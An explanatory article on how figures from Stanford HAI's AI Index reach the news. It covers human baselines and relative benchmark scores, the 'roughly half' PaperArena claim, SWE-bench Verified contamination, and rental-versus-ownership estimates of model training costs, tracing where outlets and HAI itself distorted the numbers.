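# The Stanford AI Index in the News: How Its Figures Are Reported and Where the Reporting Goes Wrong

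## What is the AI Index, and how do its figures reach the news?

The AI Index is an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that collects data on artificial intelligence (AI). It covers the computing power behind AI systems, their test scores, investment in them, the laws governments pass and public opinion. The first edition came out at the end of November 2017 and the ninth in April 2026. Journalists, banks and bloggers quote each new edition for short, striking claims about the state of AI.

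The AI Index grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and Mary Horvitz set up and endowed in 2014. AI100 reviews the field every few years. Its director, the bioengineer Russ Altman, wanted "a more continuous set of collected metrics" between reviews, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, the university's 2017 announcement. The index was modeled on measures like gross domestic product or the S&P 500 index of share prices.

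The steering committee of the latest edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has eighteen members. Most come from universities and research institutes, including the two co-chairs, Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of SRI International. Four have posts at companies that build AI models: Jack Clark at Anthropic, James Manyika at Google, Juan Carlos Niebles at Salesforce and Yoav Shoham at AI21 Labs. The front matter shows the logos of supporting partners and of analytics and research partners. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, helped develop the new chapter on science. HAI also asks readers for donations, for instance below the web version of that chapter, Stanford HAI's *Science* (2026).

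HAI calls the Index independent and presents it as neutral measurement in a field where interested parties produce much of the data. The committee list is a reason to treat that claim with some care, though it is not evidence that anyone has distorted a figure. The source of each number matters more to a reader of headlines, because the Index team computes only some of them. The credit line under each chart gives the source. The count of AI publications in the natural sciences, which the team drew from the Web of Science database, is credited to "AI Index", and the count of notable AI models is credited to Epoch AI, a research group that picks the models by hand. In the first chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the team warns that this list of models is "not a census". LinkedIn, GitHub, the consultancy McKinsey and several other firms also supply data.

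Many of the figures that reach the news are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to test AI systems. A human baseline is the score that a group of people achieved on a benchmark, and it serves as the mark for "human level". The group may be a panel of specialists or a handful of students, and they may have had an hour or a week. "Better than humans" therefore means that a system scored higher than that particular group on that benchmark.

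### From a study to a headline

HAI says in its introduction that media outlets cite the report, but gives no count. The evidence on how the report's figures spread comes from individual cases, which can show where a claim went wrong but not how often that happens.

A figure starts in a research paper or dataset, where a reader can find out who took the test, when, and with which models. The Index team condenses this to a chart and a paragraph in one of nine chapters, then to a sentence or two if it is included in the numbered highlights that open the chapter. Dates are among the first details to be lost. For example, one highlight in the full science chapter, Stanford HAI's *Science* (2026), is that "frontier models" reach about 17% on BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. A table eleven pages later identifies the models as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both date from 2024,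 and neither was close to the frontier when the report came out.

The report opens with fifteen "top takeaways," and most coverage draws on them. HAI also publishes its own summary article on the day of release. For the 2026 edition, this was *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), which condenses the report into twelve points and introduces some small errors. Adoption of generative AI in the United Arab Emirates is 64% in the report but 54% in the article. The article also credits astronomy's first foundation model, a large model that researchers can adapt to many uses, with automating observations across ten telescopes. In the report, that model is AION-1, which learned from data on 200 million celestial objects, and a separate agent called StarWhisper automates the telescope observations.

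Newsrooms, chart sites and newsletters then repeat the figures, often without saying what they measure. HAI gives three investment totals for 2025: $581.7 billion of corporate investment worldwide, $344.7 billion of private investment worldwide, and $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States. The website Corsummit reported that the United States had captured $344 billion of the $581 billion, but the $344 billion is private investment for the whole world.

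A repost also preserves whichever version of the report its writer saw. In a copy of the first chapter from 14 April 2026, GPT-4o's annual water use may exceed the drinking needs of 12 million people, but the full report gives the figure as 1.2 million. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* gives the 12 million figure and attributes it to Stanford with the words "Stanford estimates".

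HAI deliberately makes this copying easy. Anyone may download the charts and raw data, and may republish the report under a licence that requires credit and forbids altered copies. An editor in a hurry gets a ready-made chart and sentence, and can attribute both to Stanford. But the licence doesn't require anyone to copy the paragraph next to the chart, which contains many of the definitions and caveats.

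### "Human scientists trounce the best AI agents"

In April 2026 the journal *Nature* ran a news story on the new edition, headlined "Human scientists trounce the best AI agents on complex tasks". An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. The website Claw Times repeated the story's central claim, that the best agents do roughly half as well as specialists with PhDs. It also included Gil's milder remark to *Nature* that agents are "wonderful" but people are far from knowing how to use them well.

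The "half" figure is a highlight of the science chapter, where the team writes that the best agents score roughly half as high as PhD experts on "end-to-end scientific research tasks", citing PaperArena and BixBench. Other benchmarks in the chapter might seem to bear on the claim, but the scores don't all support the same conclusion.

| Benchmark | What it tests | AI score | Human score given |
|---|---|---|---|
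| PaperArena | Questions that draw on several AI papers | 38.8% | 83.5% |
| BixBench | Analysis of biological data | about 17% | none |
| AstaBench | Over 2,400 problems, from literature search to data analysis | about 0.53 | none |
| PHYBench | 500 original physics problems | 36.9% | 61.9% |
| ChemBench | Over 2,700 chemistry questions | above the experts' average | no figure |

Only PaperArena supports "roughly half", since the agent's score of 38.8 is 46% of the experts' 83.5. AstaBench's 0.53 is the agent's average score, not a comparison with experts. The team also places the best agents well below experts on AstaBench, but doesn't give an expert score.

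Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PaperArena*, chose 100 papers from 14,435 AI papers published in 2025. Half of the 100 were typical of the main research trends, and half came from areas with few papers. Three language models drafted 2,875 questions about the chosen papers. Experts with doctorates discarded most of the drafts, rewrote the remaining 784 and worked out the answers. Some questions ask for values from a bar chart, and others ask for the percentage by which a method improves on a result in another, cited paper. The agent gets a question and one paper, and may take up to forty steps to search the web, look up references, query a database of conference papers and run code. GPT-4o then marks the answer right or wrong.

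For the human baseline, the researchers recruited three doctoral students in computer science, who had 16 hours over two days to answer a subset of 200 questions. They could use web search, Python and GPT-4o, and they got 167 right. The best AI result on the full set came from a group of cooperating agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The evidence for the gap is strong for the models tested. The subset has almost the same mix of question types and difficulties as the full set, and reweighting the best agent's results for the difference moves its score by less than 0.1 percentage points. The researchers also marked the subset by hand and agreed with GPT-4o about 98% of the time. On the hardest open-ended questions, the students scored 82% and the best agent scored 14%.

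But the people and AI systems tested in PaperArena don't form hypotheses or run experiments. They answer questions about existing papers, all of them about AI. The chapter's paragraph on PaperArena describes this correctly, but the Index team called the task "end-to-end scientific research" in both the highlight and the introduction to that part of the chapter. That exaggeration therefore began at Stanford, before any reporter covered it. The phrase "PhD experts" dates from before the Index. Wang and colleagues use it in their results table for the same people they elsewhere call PhD candidates.

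*Nature*'s newsroom added the word "trounce" and kept the highlight's present tense. The nine models tested all dated from July 2025 or earlier, so "the best AI agents" were at least nine months old when the headline ran, which is a long time in this field.

### A news story becomes a study

*Nature* publishes peer-reviewed research and also employs reporters, so a reader who sees only the name can mistake a news item for a scientific paper. Several websites made this mistake. PixelMind AI's *Nature Study* announced a "landmark study published in Nature". AI Prompt Packs' *Human Scientists Still Outperform AI on Complex Research Tasks* used the same phrase and described supposed findings, including a gap in "creative hypothesis generation and multi-step experimental design". According to Aesop Academy (2026), the research had tested whether agents and experts could recover from unexpected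 complications.

PaperArena measured none of this, and the Index team did not run a contest between scientists and agents. The writers seem to have inferred the experiment from the headline. The relabelling matters because it leads readers to mistake a summary of someone else's benchmark, with three students as the human comparison, for a peer-reviewed trial.

By August a different version of the story had appeared in Chinese. *智能的边界* ("The boundaries of intelligence"), a post on the portal ifeng (科技小蘑菇, 2026), described an industry report that *Nature* had released. The post's main subject was a real experiment that came much closer to the headline's claim. Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, about $3,000 worth of model use and the topics of two unpublished conference submissions, and had them do the research and write it up. The agents spent less than half of their budget.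 Expert reviewers scored the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, finding the experiments odd and the conclusions too broad for so few tests.

Two papers are a small sample. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported in November on a larger study, which involved 900 agents in 35 laboratories. Its results were more favorable. The agents produced rigorous research, though it was less novel than human work and they still needed human guidance. These two studies are more informative about whether agents can do science than the figure "roughly half".

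### Opposite headlines from one report

On the same day as its post about the *Nature* "study", Aesop Academy published another about the AI Index itself, with nearly the reverse message. Aesop Academy wrote that agents' success on "real-world tasks" had leapt from 20% to 77.3%, and that this was perhaps the biggest story in the report. The openings of the two posts don't show that both claims come from the same 400-page report. Lynch also gives the 77.3% figure, and attributes it to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. "Real-world tasks" is Lynch's description of those jobs, which Aesop Academy repeated without naming the benchmark in that sentence.

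Other outlets also led with records. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) opened with models outperforming human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, in wording close to the Index's first top takeaway.

*Nature*'s reporters must have got their headline from the chapter itself, or from someone who had read it, because PaperArena is in none of the fifteen takeaways and Lynch leaves it out as well. The takeaway on science begins "AI models for science can outperform human scientists", based on ChemBench, and the poor results on replicating astrophysics papers appear only in the text underneath. Both the takeaway and *Nature*'s headline are based on real scores. Models did well on ChemBench's self-contained chemistry questions, but the models of mid-2025 did badly on PaperArena, which requires long searches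 through several documents.

In 2017 the coverage was more uniform, and it leaned towards doubt. The Verge's story of 1 December, reposted on a blog that day in *Artificial intelligence isn’t as clever as we think* (reneeshastaus, 2017), began with the admission in the Index that people were "flying blind" when they judged what AI could do. MIT Technology Review had run *Progress in AI isn’t as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017) the day before. Bloomberg View's *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer* (2017) took from the report that researchers were hardly closer to replicating human intelligence than they had been decades earlier. The World Economic Forum (2017) repeated the warning from the Index's makers that their data were far from comprehensive.

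News reports can also exaggerate doubts about AI. Shoham had said that computers still lacked "the common sense or the general intelligence of even a 5-year-old". PJ Media's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported this just before Christmas under a headline that continued "Dumber Than a 5-Year-Old, No Smarter Than a Rat". Shoham's sentence had begun by praising the "truly amazing strides" of the past decade, and it named two specific things that computers lacked.

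## Does the report say that AI has surpassed humans?

The report says that AI has matched or surpassed humans on some benchmarks. In the first takeaway of the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI writes that several leading models "meet or exceed human baselines" on PhD-level science questions, competition mathematics and multimodal reasoning (questions that combine text with images). That claim is about test scores, but the first highlight of the chapter on benchmarks, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), makes the broader claim that AI capability is "surpassing human-level performance". The paragraph below it gives no human score and mentions only one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the best model of 2025 got 38.3%. Lynch, writing for HAI's website, replaced "human baselines" with "human capabilities".

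Much of the coverage of AI against humans goes back to a single chart in this chapter, which HAI updates each year.

### How the chart works

The 2026 chart has eleven lines, one for each benchmark, and a horizontal line at 100% for the human baseline. Raw scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable, so the Index team turns each year's best score into a relative score:

relative score = (best model's score ÷ human baseline) × 100

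On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score in 2025 was 93%. The human baseline of 81.2% comes from experts who checked the questions. Dividing 93 by 81.2 gives a relative score of about 115%.

Dividing by the human baseline limits how high a line can rise, because no model can get more than 100% of the questions right. For GPQA Diamond the limit is 123%, which is 100 divided by the experts' score of 81.2. A line can flatten soon after it crosses the human mark because models have few questions left to get right, and this may look like AI leveling off a little above people. The ratio can also make a lead look small. Models got 7% of the GPQA Diamond questions wrong and the experts got 18.8% wrong, so the experts made more than two and a half times as many mistakes.

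The choice of baseline matters even more, as some of the chapter's other scores show.

| Benchmark | Best AI score | Human score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93% | 81.2% (expert validators) | 115% |
| MMMU | 88.2% | 88.6% (best expert) | 99.5% |
| MMMU | 88.2% | 82.6% (mark used in 2025) | 107% |
| LongBench v2 | 57.7% | 53.7% (experts with 15 minutes) | 107% |
| Video-MMMU | 66% | 74.4% | 89% |
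| ClockBench | 50.6% | 90.1% | 56% |

MMMU is a benchmark of college-level questions with diagrams, charts and tables. The previous edition's chapter, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), put the human mark at 82.6%. The 2026 chapter instead compares models with the best human expert, at 88.6%. The AI score in its MMMU chart is well above the old mark but 0.4 percentage points below the new one, so the takeaway that models "meet or exceed" the baseline in multimodal reasoning is wrong by that small margin. The body of the chapter more carefully describes models as having "reached or approached" the human mark.

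LongBench v2 tests comprehension of very long texts. The best model outscored the human experts but still got more than 40% of the questions wrong. The experts worked under a 15-minute limit and would probably have done better with several hours.

The human-comparison chart covers only selected benchmarks, as the "Select" at the start of its title indicates, and it omits the last three in the table. A chart that included reading clocks and doing household chores would give a different impression of the same models.

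### Who are the humans?

A human baseline can come from very few people. The usual one for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, is 90%, the score of one three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who published MATH in 2021, also tested a computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics and who scored about 40%. Either score could serve as "human level", depending on who is chosen for the comparison.

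*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), by Simone Tedeschi and colleagues, examines claims of superhuman language ability on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two English-language benchmarks still on HAI's chart. On several SuperGLUE tasks, people had answered only a small sample of the questions while the models took the full test, and some of the official answers were wrong. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, reviews 115 human baselines and concludes that the methods were generally neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons with AI.

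The models that Tedeschi and colleagues discussed are long out of date, but better models don't make an unreliable human baseline more reliable. Errors in the baseline matter more when the gap between the model and human scores is small. A 12-point lead on GPQA Diamond would remain despite a fair amount of error, but a 0.4-point difference on MMMU wouldn't.

One possible remedy is to draw several human lines instead of one. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses published human scores to place groups with different levels of expertise on the same scale as AI models. A reader could then see whether a model is closer to a layperson or a specialist. According to the post, though, a single scale of ability fits only approximately.

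### "AI now beats humans at basic tasks"

The first takeaway of the 2024 edition was "AI beats humans on some tasks, but not on all". *Nature*'s headline that April began "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". In the text of the takeaway, the Index team listed competition-level mathematics among the tasks on which AI still trailed people, while *Nature*'s reporter listed it among those on which AI systems "very nearly match or exceed human performance". Both descriptions fit the data, because the best system had solved 84.3% of the MATH problems, which is 94% of the human mark of 90%. The headline fits the data less well, because it turned "very nearly match" into "beats" and left out "but not on all". *Nature* introduced this distortion, although it did add in the headline that new benchmarks were needed.

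The website New Atlas published a broader version that month, under the headline "AI now surpasses humans in almost all performance benchmarks".

Two weeks after *Nature*'s story, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published a reply, *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (Mitchell, 2024). Mitchell didn't dispute the scores but objected to inferring an ability from a benchmark named after it, since a test called "reading comprehension" doesn't necessarily measure reading comprehension in general. Mitchell calls such a name a "wishful mnemonic" because it describes what the test's makers hope to measure.

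Mitchell gives four reasons why a high score can mislead. The model may have seen the questions and answers during training. It may have seen very similar questions and learned to reuse their patterns. It may have found a shortcut, like the system that seemed to recognize skin cancer but relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler. And even a score with none of these problems may not predict how well the model does in the real world, though a person's score often does.

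Later evidence supports all of these to some degree. In 2026, OpenAI found contamination in a major coding benchmark, whose answers had leaked through training data (discussed below). The 2026 chapter also describes a planning experiment that tests reliance on familiar patterns. GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 tasks, one more than LAMA, a conventional planning program. When the researchers disguised the wording of the tasks without changing their structure, LAMA's total stayed the same and GPT-5's fell to 152. Familiar wording had evidently helped GPT-5, but it can't explain the whole score.

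The chapter's studies of clock reading resemble the ruler example. Researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial images of clocks. The models got better at reading clocks in familiar styles but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands.

The best evidence of the gap between tests and work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. According to HAI, models came close to the human baseline on a software engineering benchmark that same year. The two tests cover different kinds of work, so the comparison isn't exact, but the 2.5% result suggests that the benchmark didn't measure readiness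 for paid work.

The criticism of the headline was right, because a win on a benchmark doesn't prove a general ability. But Mitchell's argument leaves open how good the models of 2024 were. It doesn't show that they lacked the ability, and Mitchell doesn't estimate how much of any particular score comes from contamination or shortcuts.

Republishers of the chart left out the distinction. The chart site Voronoi redrew the 2025 version with eight benchmarks in *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*, under the subheading "AI Models are Surpassing Human Performance". It labeled the benchmarks with names such as "visual reasoning", which Mitchell had warned about. The venture capital firm BOND used a line from the same edition in a presentation for investors, on a slide that describes AI as surpassing "Human Levels of Accuracy & Realism, per Stanford HAI". The line shows scores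 on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 academic and professional subjects, with a human baseline of 89.8%. MMLU doesn't measure realism, so the slide attributes to Stanford a claim that the data can't support.

### "From 60% to near 100%"

In 2026 the problem was with a different line of the chart, SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. A model gets the code and a description of the problem and has to write a working fix. In February 2026 the top model on the chapter's leaderboard, Claude 4.5 Opus, solved 76.8% of the problems. Yet according to the first takeaway, performance rose from 60% to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline" in one year.

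Both figures can be right, because "near 100%" is a score relative to a baseline. But on the web page that summarizes the report, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the sentence follows "near 100%" with "in a single year" and doesn't mention a baseline. Anyone who reads only that page is likely to think that AI can fix almost every problem on the benchmark, when the best model failed on nearly one in four. The sentence beside the chart in the chapter also omits the baseline, although the sentence before it places models below the baseline.

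Most likely, the full report included the qualifier "of the human baseline" from the start and someone shortened the wording for the web. Analytics Drift's *The Stanford AI Index 2026 Is Out* (2026), which appeared within about a day of the release, already includes the qualifier, so HAI doesn't seem to have added it later in response to complaints. The Maltese government agency MDIA also included it when it reproduced the takeaway in May.

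The Decoder, ScienceBlog (2026) and Stark Insider's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index* (2026) reported a jump from 60% to nearly 100% without the baseline. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* copied the sentence word for word from HAI's web page, so in that case, at least, the omission clearly came from Stanford.

The AI Accelerator Institute, a trade website, published both versions. *The age of AI evangelism is over* (AI Accelerator Institute, 2026) reports scores reaching nearly 100% "of the human baseline", while *8 stats that show AI got smarter faster than it got safer* reports "SWE-bench near 100%" and bases its advice to buyers on that figure. The more careful article also shares several phrases with Analytics Drift's article, so the two probably aren't independent examples of good practice.

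Readers can't check the relative score, because HAI doesn't give the human baseline in the chart, its footnote or the chapter's appendix. The baseline could arguably be 100%, since the benchmark consists of problems that human programmers eventually fixed. The relative score would then equal the raw score, 76.8%. For the relative score to be "near 100%", the baseline must be lower, perhaps between 77% and 80%.

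The starting figure of 60% is just as puzzling. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI gave the best score for 2024 as 71.7%. If that were 60% of the human baseline, the baseline would be almost 120%, which is impossible. Either the team used a different score for 2024, or the 60% is a raw score and the sentence mixes two scales. With a baseline of 77% to 80%, a relative score of 60% corresponds to a raw score of about 46% to 48%. The rise over the year could be about 30 percentage points or only 5, depending on the 2024 score used. Neither comparison is fully reliable, because the 2026 leaderboard runs every model with the same agent software, while the earlier figure came from a company announcement.

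OpenAI, which released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, stopped using it seven weeks before the 2026 Index came out. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that tests were flawed and that answers had leaked into training data. It has sections on contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are all among the ten best models in HAI's chart. Leaked answers raise scores, while tests that reject correct fixes lower them, so 76.8% could be too high or too low. HAI's passage on the benchmark doesn't mention OpenAI's decision.

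*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that nobody should publish a coding leaderboard without an audit trail. The audit trail would include checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner set of problems. It would have helped both the Index team and journalists.

### Faulty questions and full marks

HAI does warn readers in the 2026 chapter that independent tests sometimes give lower scores than developers report, though the Index assumes that company figures are accurate. One of the chapter's highlights is that popular benchmarks have "error rates up to 42%", a figure from research by Sang Truong and colleagues on nine benchmarks. The rates run from 2% for the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

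This warning itself seems to contain a mistake. The chart's vertical axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 items that a method ranks as most suspicious, not an error rate for the whole benchmark. With 50 items, every share must be a multiple of 2%, yet the chart shows 9%, 23% and 31%. The numbers are most likely counts out of 50. Forty-two out of 50 is 84%, the highest precision that the team gives for the method in the text beside the chart.

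If this is right, the researchers found 42 bad questions among the 50 most suspicious ones in GSM8K, which has more than 1,300 test questions. The confirmed faults would make up about 3% of the benchmark. The true rate could be higher, because nobody would have checked the rest in this way, but the finding would not support the claim that 42% of GSM8K is faulty.

Even a few percent of mistakes in the answer key can matter once models score above 90%, since they may account for some of the models' remaining "errors". At that stage a benchmark also stops separating good models from better ones, which researchers call saturation. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one percentage point apart on MMLU, but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options per question instead of four. By early 2026 MMLU-Pro was becoming saturated too, with the top 15 models within about four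 points of each other. A new model can therefore be much better than the last one and barely move the line on HAI's chart.

### What AI has become able to do since

Whether *Nature*'s headline followed from the 2023 scores is a separate question from how capable AI is at the end of 2026. The evidence on AI's current capability has changed very quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, up from the best agent's 2.5% thirteen months earlier. This comparison with humans is better than most of those on HAI's chart, because paid professionals did the same projects. The agent still fell short of the professionals on nearly six projects in ten.

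In mathematics, AI has moved well beyond competition problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that dates from 1991. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The company's model Claude had found the proof with his guidance. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several of the usual doubts about benchmarks don't apply to this proof. No existing solution could have leaked into the training data, a computer checked every step, and no human had proved the hypothesis before.

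We can learn little from these results about the "basic tasks" of the 2024 headline, such as reading or recognizing images. In March 2026 the best model on ClockBench still misread about half of the clocks. Better AI has not made measurement easier. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that the skills models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure.

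## What do the reported training costs measure?

The training costs in the AI Index are estimates of what it would have cost to rent the computer chips for a model's final training run. They don't come from company accounts, and they leave out salaries and the experiments that precede the final run. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) contains the figures that made the news in April 2024: about $900 for the Transformer (a 2017 model whose design underlies almost all of today's language models), $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The Index team made the estimates with Epoch AI, which also supplies the Index's list of notable models.

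### From chip-hours to dollars

Epoch's researchers begin by estimating chip-hours. One chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so if a developer has disclosed how many chips it used and for how long, they multiply the two. Otherwise they take the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, and divide it by the number that one chip completes in an hour. Chips in a large cluster never reach their rated speed, so the researchers also need the utilization rate, which is the share of that speed the chips achieve. The rest is one multiplication:

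training cost estimate = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) look for the cloud price of the type of chip used, from the provider that the developer would probably have used, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, as close as possible to the start of training. By default they take the rate for a three-year commitment, because cloud companies often charge large customers less than the list price.

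The Chinese company DeepSeek made the same calculation for its own model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek (2024) reports 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumes a market rental price of $2 an hour, which it does not report paying, for a total of $5.576 million. Almost all of those hours went into the main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Another 119,000 went into teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 into the final stage that turns it into a chatbot.

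The number of GPU hours is easier to check than the price per hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.5 million hours from the model's size and training data, about 10% below DeepSeek's number. Its cost estimate is $2.9 million, roughly half of DeepSeek's, because it assumes a lower price of about $1.16 an hour.

The hourly price of chips also accounts for much of the cost gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives $170 million for the Llama model, 30 times DeepSeek's figure. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts Llama's training at 30.84 million chip-hours, only 11 times DeepSeek's total. If Epoch used about the same number of hours, it must have priced each one at around $5.50. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, Llama would have cost $62 million. Some of the price difference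 is justified, because Meta used H100s, which are better chips than DeepSeek's H800s.

In a footnote to DeepSeek's $6 million figure, HAI mentions reports that the real development cost was much higher once salaries, capital spending and research are included. This objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the $170 million for Llama and every other figure in HAI's chart. DeepSeek itself had said that its total excluded earlier research and experiments.

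### Renting or owning

Cottier and colleagues wrote their paper partly to fill these gaps. Two of them, Loredana Fattorini and Nestor Maslej, worked on the AI Index at Stanford, and the Index helped fund the study. The team estimates that the total compute used to develop a model, including failed attempts and smaller trial versions, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, with a median of 2.2.

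They also replace the rental price, because the largest developers mostly own their chips or rent them on private terms. An owner still has the hardware after training, so the cost of a run is the value that the hardware loses in the meantime:

training cost ≈ hardware value at the start × share of value lost during training + electricity

In 2020 an Nvidia A100 chip cost $15,000, or roughly $30,600 including its share of the server and network. Because newer chips offer more computing per dollar, the researchers assume that hardware initially loses value at a rate of about 32% a year. An hour of training on a new A100 therefore uses up about $1.10 of the $30,600.

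Under this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Gemini Ultra $30 million, whereas the Index had estimated that Gemini Ultra cost almost two and a half times as much as GPT-4. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and the researchers estimate that they cost Google about $5,000 each. Cloud customers pay far more to rent them than that figure implies. Moving from rental to ownership therefore cuts GPT-4's estimate by half and Gemini Ultra's by 84%.

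The new order is also uncertain, because the estimates are too imprecise to show which model cost more. For one generation of TPU, the $5,000 is roughly the geometric mean of about $2,200, a guess at the manufacturing cost, and $12,100, the estimated price of an equivalent chip on the open market. The researchers consider their estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on ordinary graphics chips, and a factor of five for those trained on TPUs.

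For GPT-4 alone, the published estimates differ by a factor of twenty, depending on what they cover.

| What the figure covers | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware's loss of value in the final run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Renting the hardware for the final run | $78 million |
| Hardware's loss of value over all experiments and training | $90 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

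OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has indicated that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. His figure could be consistent with the $90 million for hardware if it also includes some salaries.

The researchers could compare their methods with reported spending for only two models. The training log for OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, implies a cost of $1.98 million. The rental method gives $1.5 million and the ownership method $700,000. For BLOOM, a model from an open research project, the budget implies about $1.2 million for the final run. The ownership estimate of $800,000 to $900,000 is closer to that than the rental estimate of $2 million. Either method can be far off for a single model, and two cases are too few to show which is better in general.

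The growth rate of training costs is much more dependable than the cost estimates themselves. In their summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier and colleagues estimate that costs have grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Estimates based on rental prices give 2.6. The two rates are close because a method that doubles every estimate leaves the growth between them unchanged. A headline about soaring costs is therefore better supported than any of the dollar figures in the article.

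The summary also breaks down the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hardware makes up 47–67%, research staff (including their company shares) 29–49%, and energy 2–6%.

Cottier and colleagues recommend the ownership method for frontier models wherever the data allow it. The Index team linked to the paper in the 2025 edition but kept rental prices for its chart. It did revise some estimates, lowering the Transformer's from about $900 to $670. The figures are adjusted for inflation, which should push old prices up, so Epoch must have changed its other inputs.

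### "Soaring" and "surging"

ZDNET's *Gen AI training costs soar yet risks are poorly measured* and Silicon Republic's *The cost of training AI is surging, report warns* (2024) had two of the more dramatic headlines in April 2024, but the reporting under them was careful. Both quoted the report's sentence that GPT-4 used "an estimated $78 million worth of compute", so readers could see that the number was an estimate and covered only computing. ZDNET also named Epoch AI. Campus Technology's *Industry Leading Academia in AI Research* (2024) kept the words "estimated" and "compute" by quoting Stanford as well. Copying the report's wording preserved the caveats in these articles, although copying spread an omission in the case of SWE-bench.

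Stanford's own news article was less precise. In Stanford HAI's *Inside The New AI Index* (2024), Maslej, the edition's editor-in-chief, wrote that "new estimates" suggested GPT-4 had cost $78 million to train, and that Gemini's "price tag" was $191 million. He omitted the word "compute", and "price tag" suggests an amount that Google paid. The text for Voronoi's 2024 chart explained that the estimates were based on rental prices, but then stated the same figures simply as costs. RTInsights' *Stanford's 2024 AI Index Report Highlights Key Trends* put both GPT-4 and Gemini at over $100 million, which matches Altman's remark about GPT-4 but not the Index's figure for that model.

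That September the investment site AltIndex published *AI Model Training Cost Have Skyrocketed by more than 4,300% Since 2020*. The arithmetic is correct, because Gemini Ultra's $191 million is 44 times the $4.3 million for GPT-3. But the percentage depends on ending the comparison with Gemini Ultra, the model whose estimate changes most with the method. Ending with GPT-4 gives a rise of about 1,700%, and at Epoch's growth rate, costs would have risen about 2,000% in the three and a half years between GPT-3 and Gemini.

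AltIndex also wrote that Gemini's training cost "stood between $30 million and $191 million", as though these were the ends of one range. They are separate estimates, one based on owning the chips and the other on renting them. AltIndex credited the AI Index with the forecast of billion-dollar training runs by 2027, which came from Cottier and colleagues. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance, a trade group, republished the text, including the merged range.

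In 2025, Visual Capitalist's *Charted* kept "estimated" and mentioned cloud rental prices, but explained them incorrectly, saying that costs mount up because companies rent thousands of supercomputers for weeks and that Google "spent" $192 million on Gemini Ultra. It also attributed up to 49% of the model's cost to research staff. That share comes from Epoch's estimate of the full development cost, while the $192 million includes no salaries.

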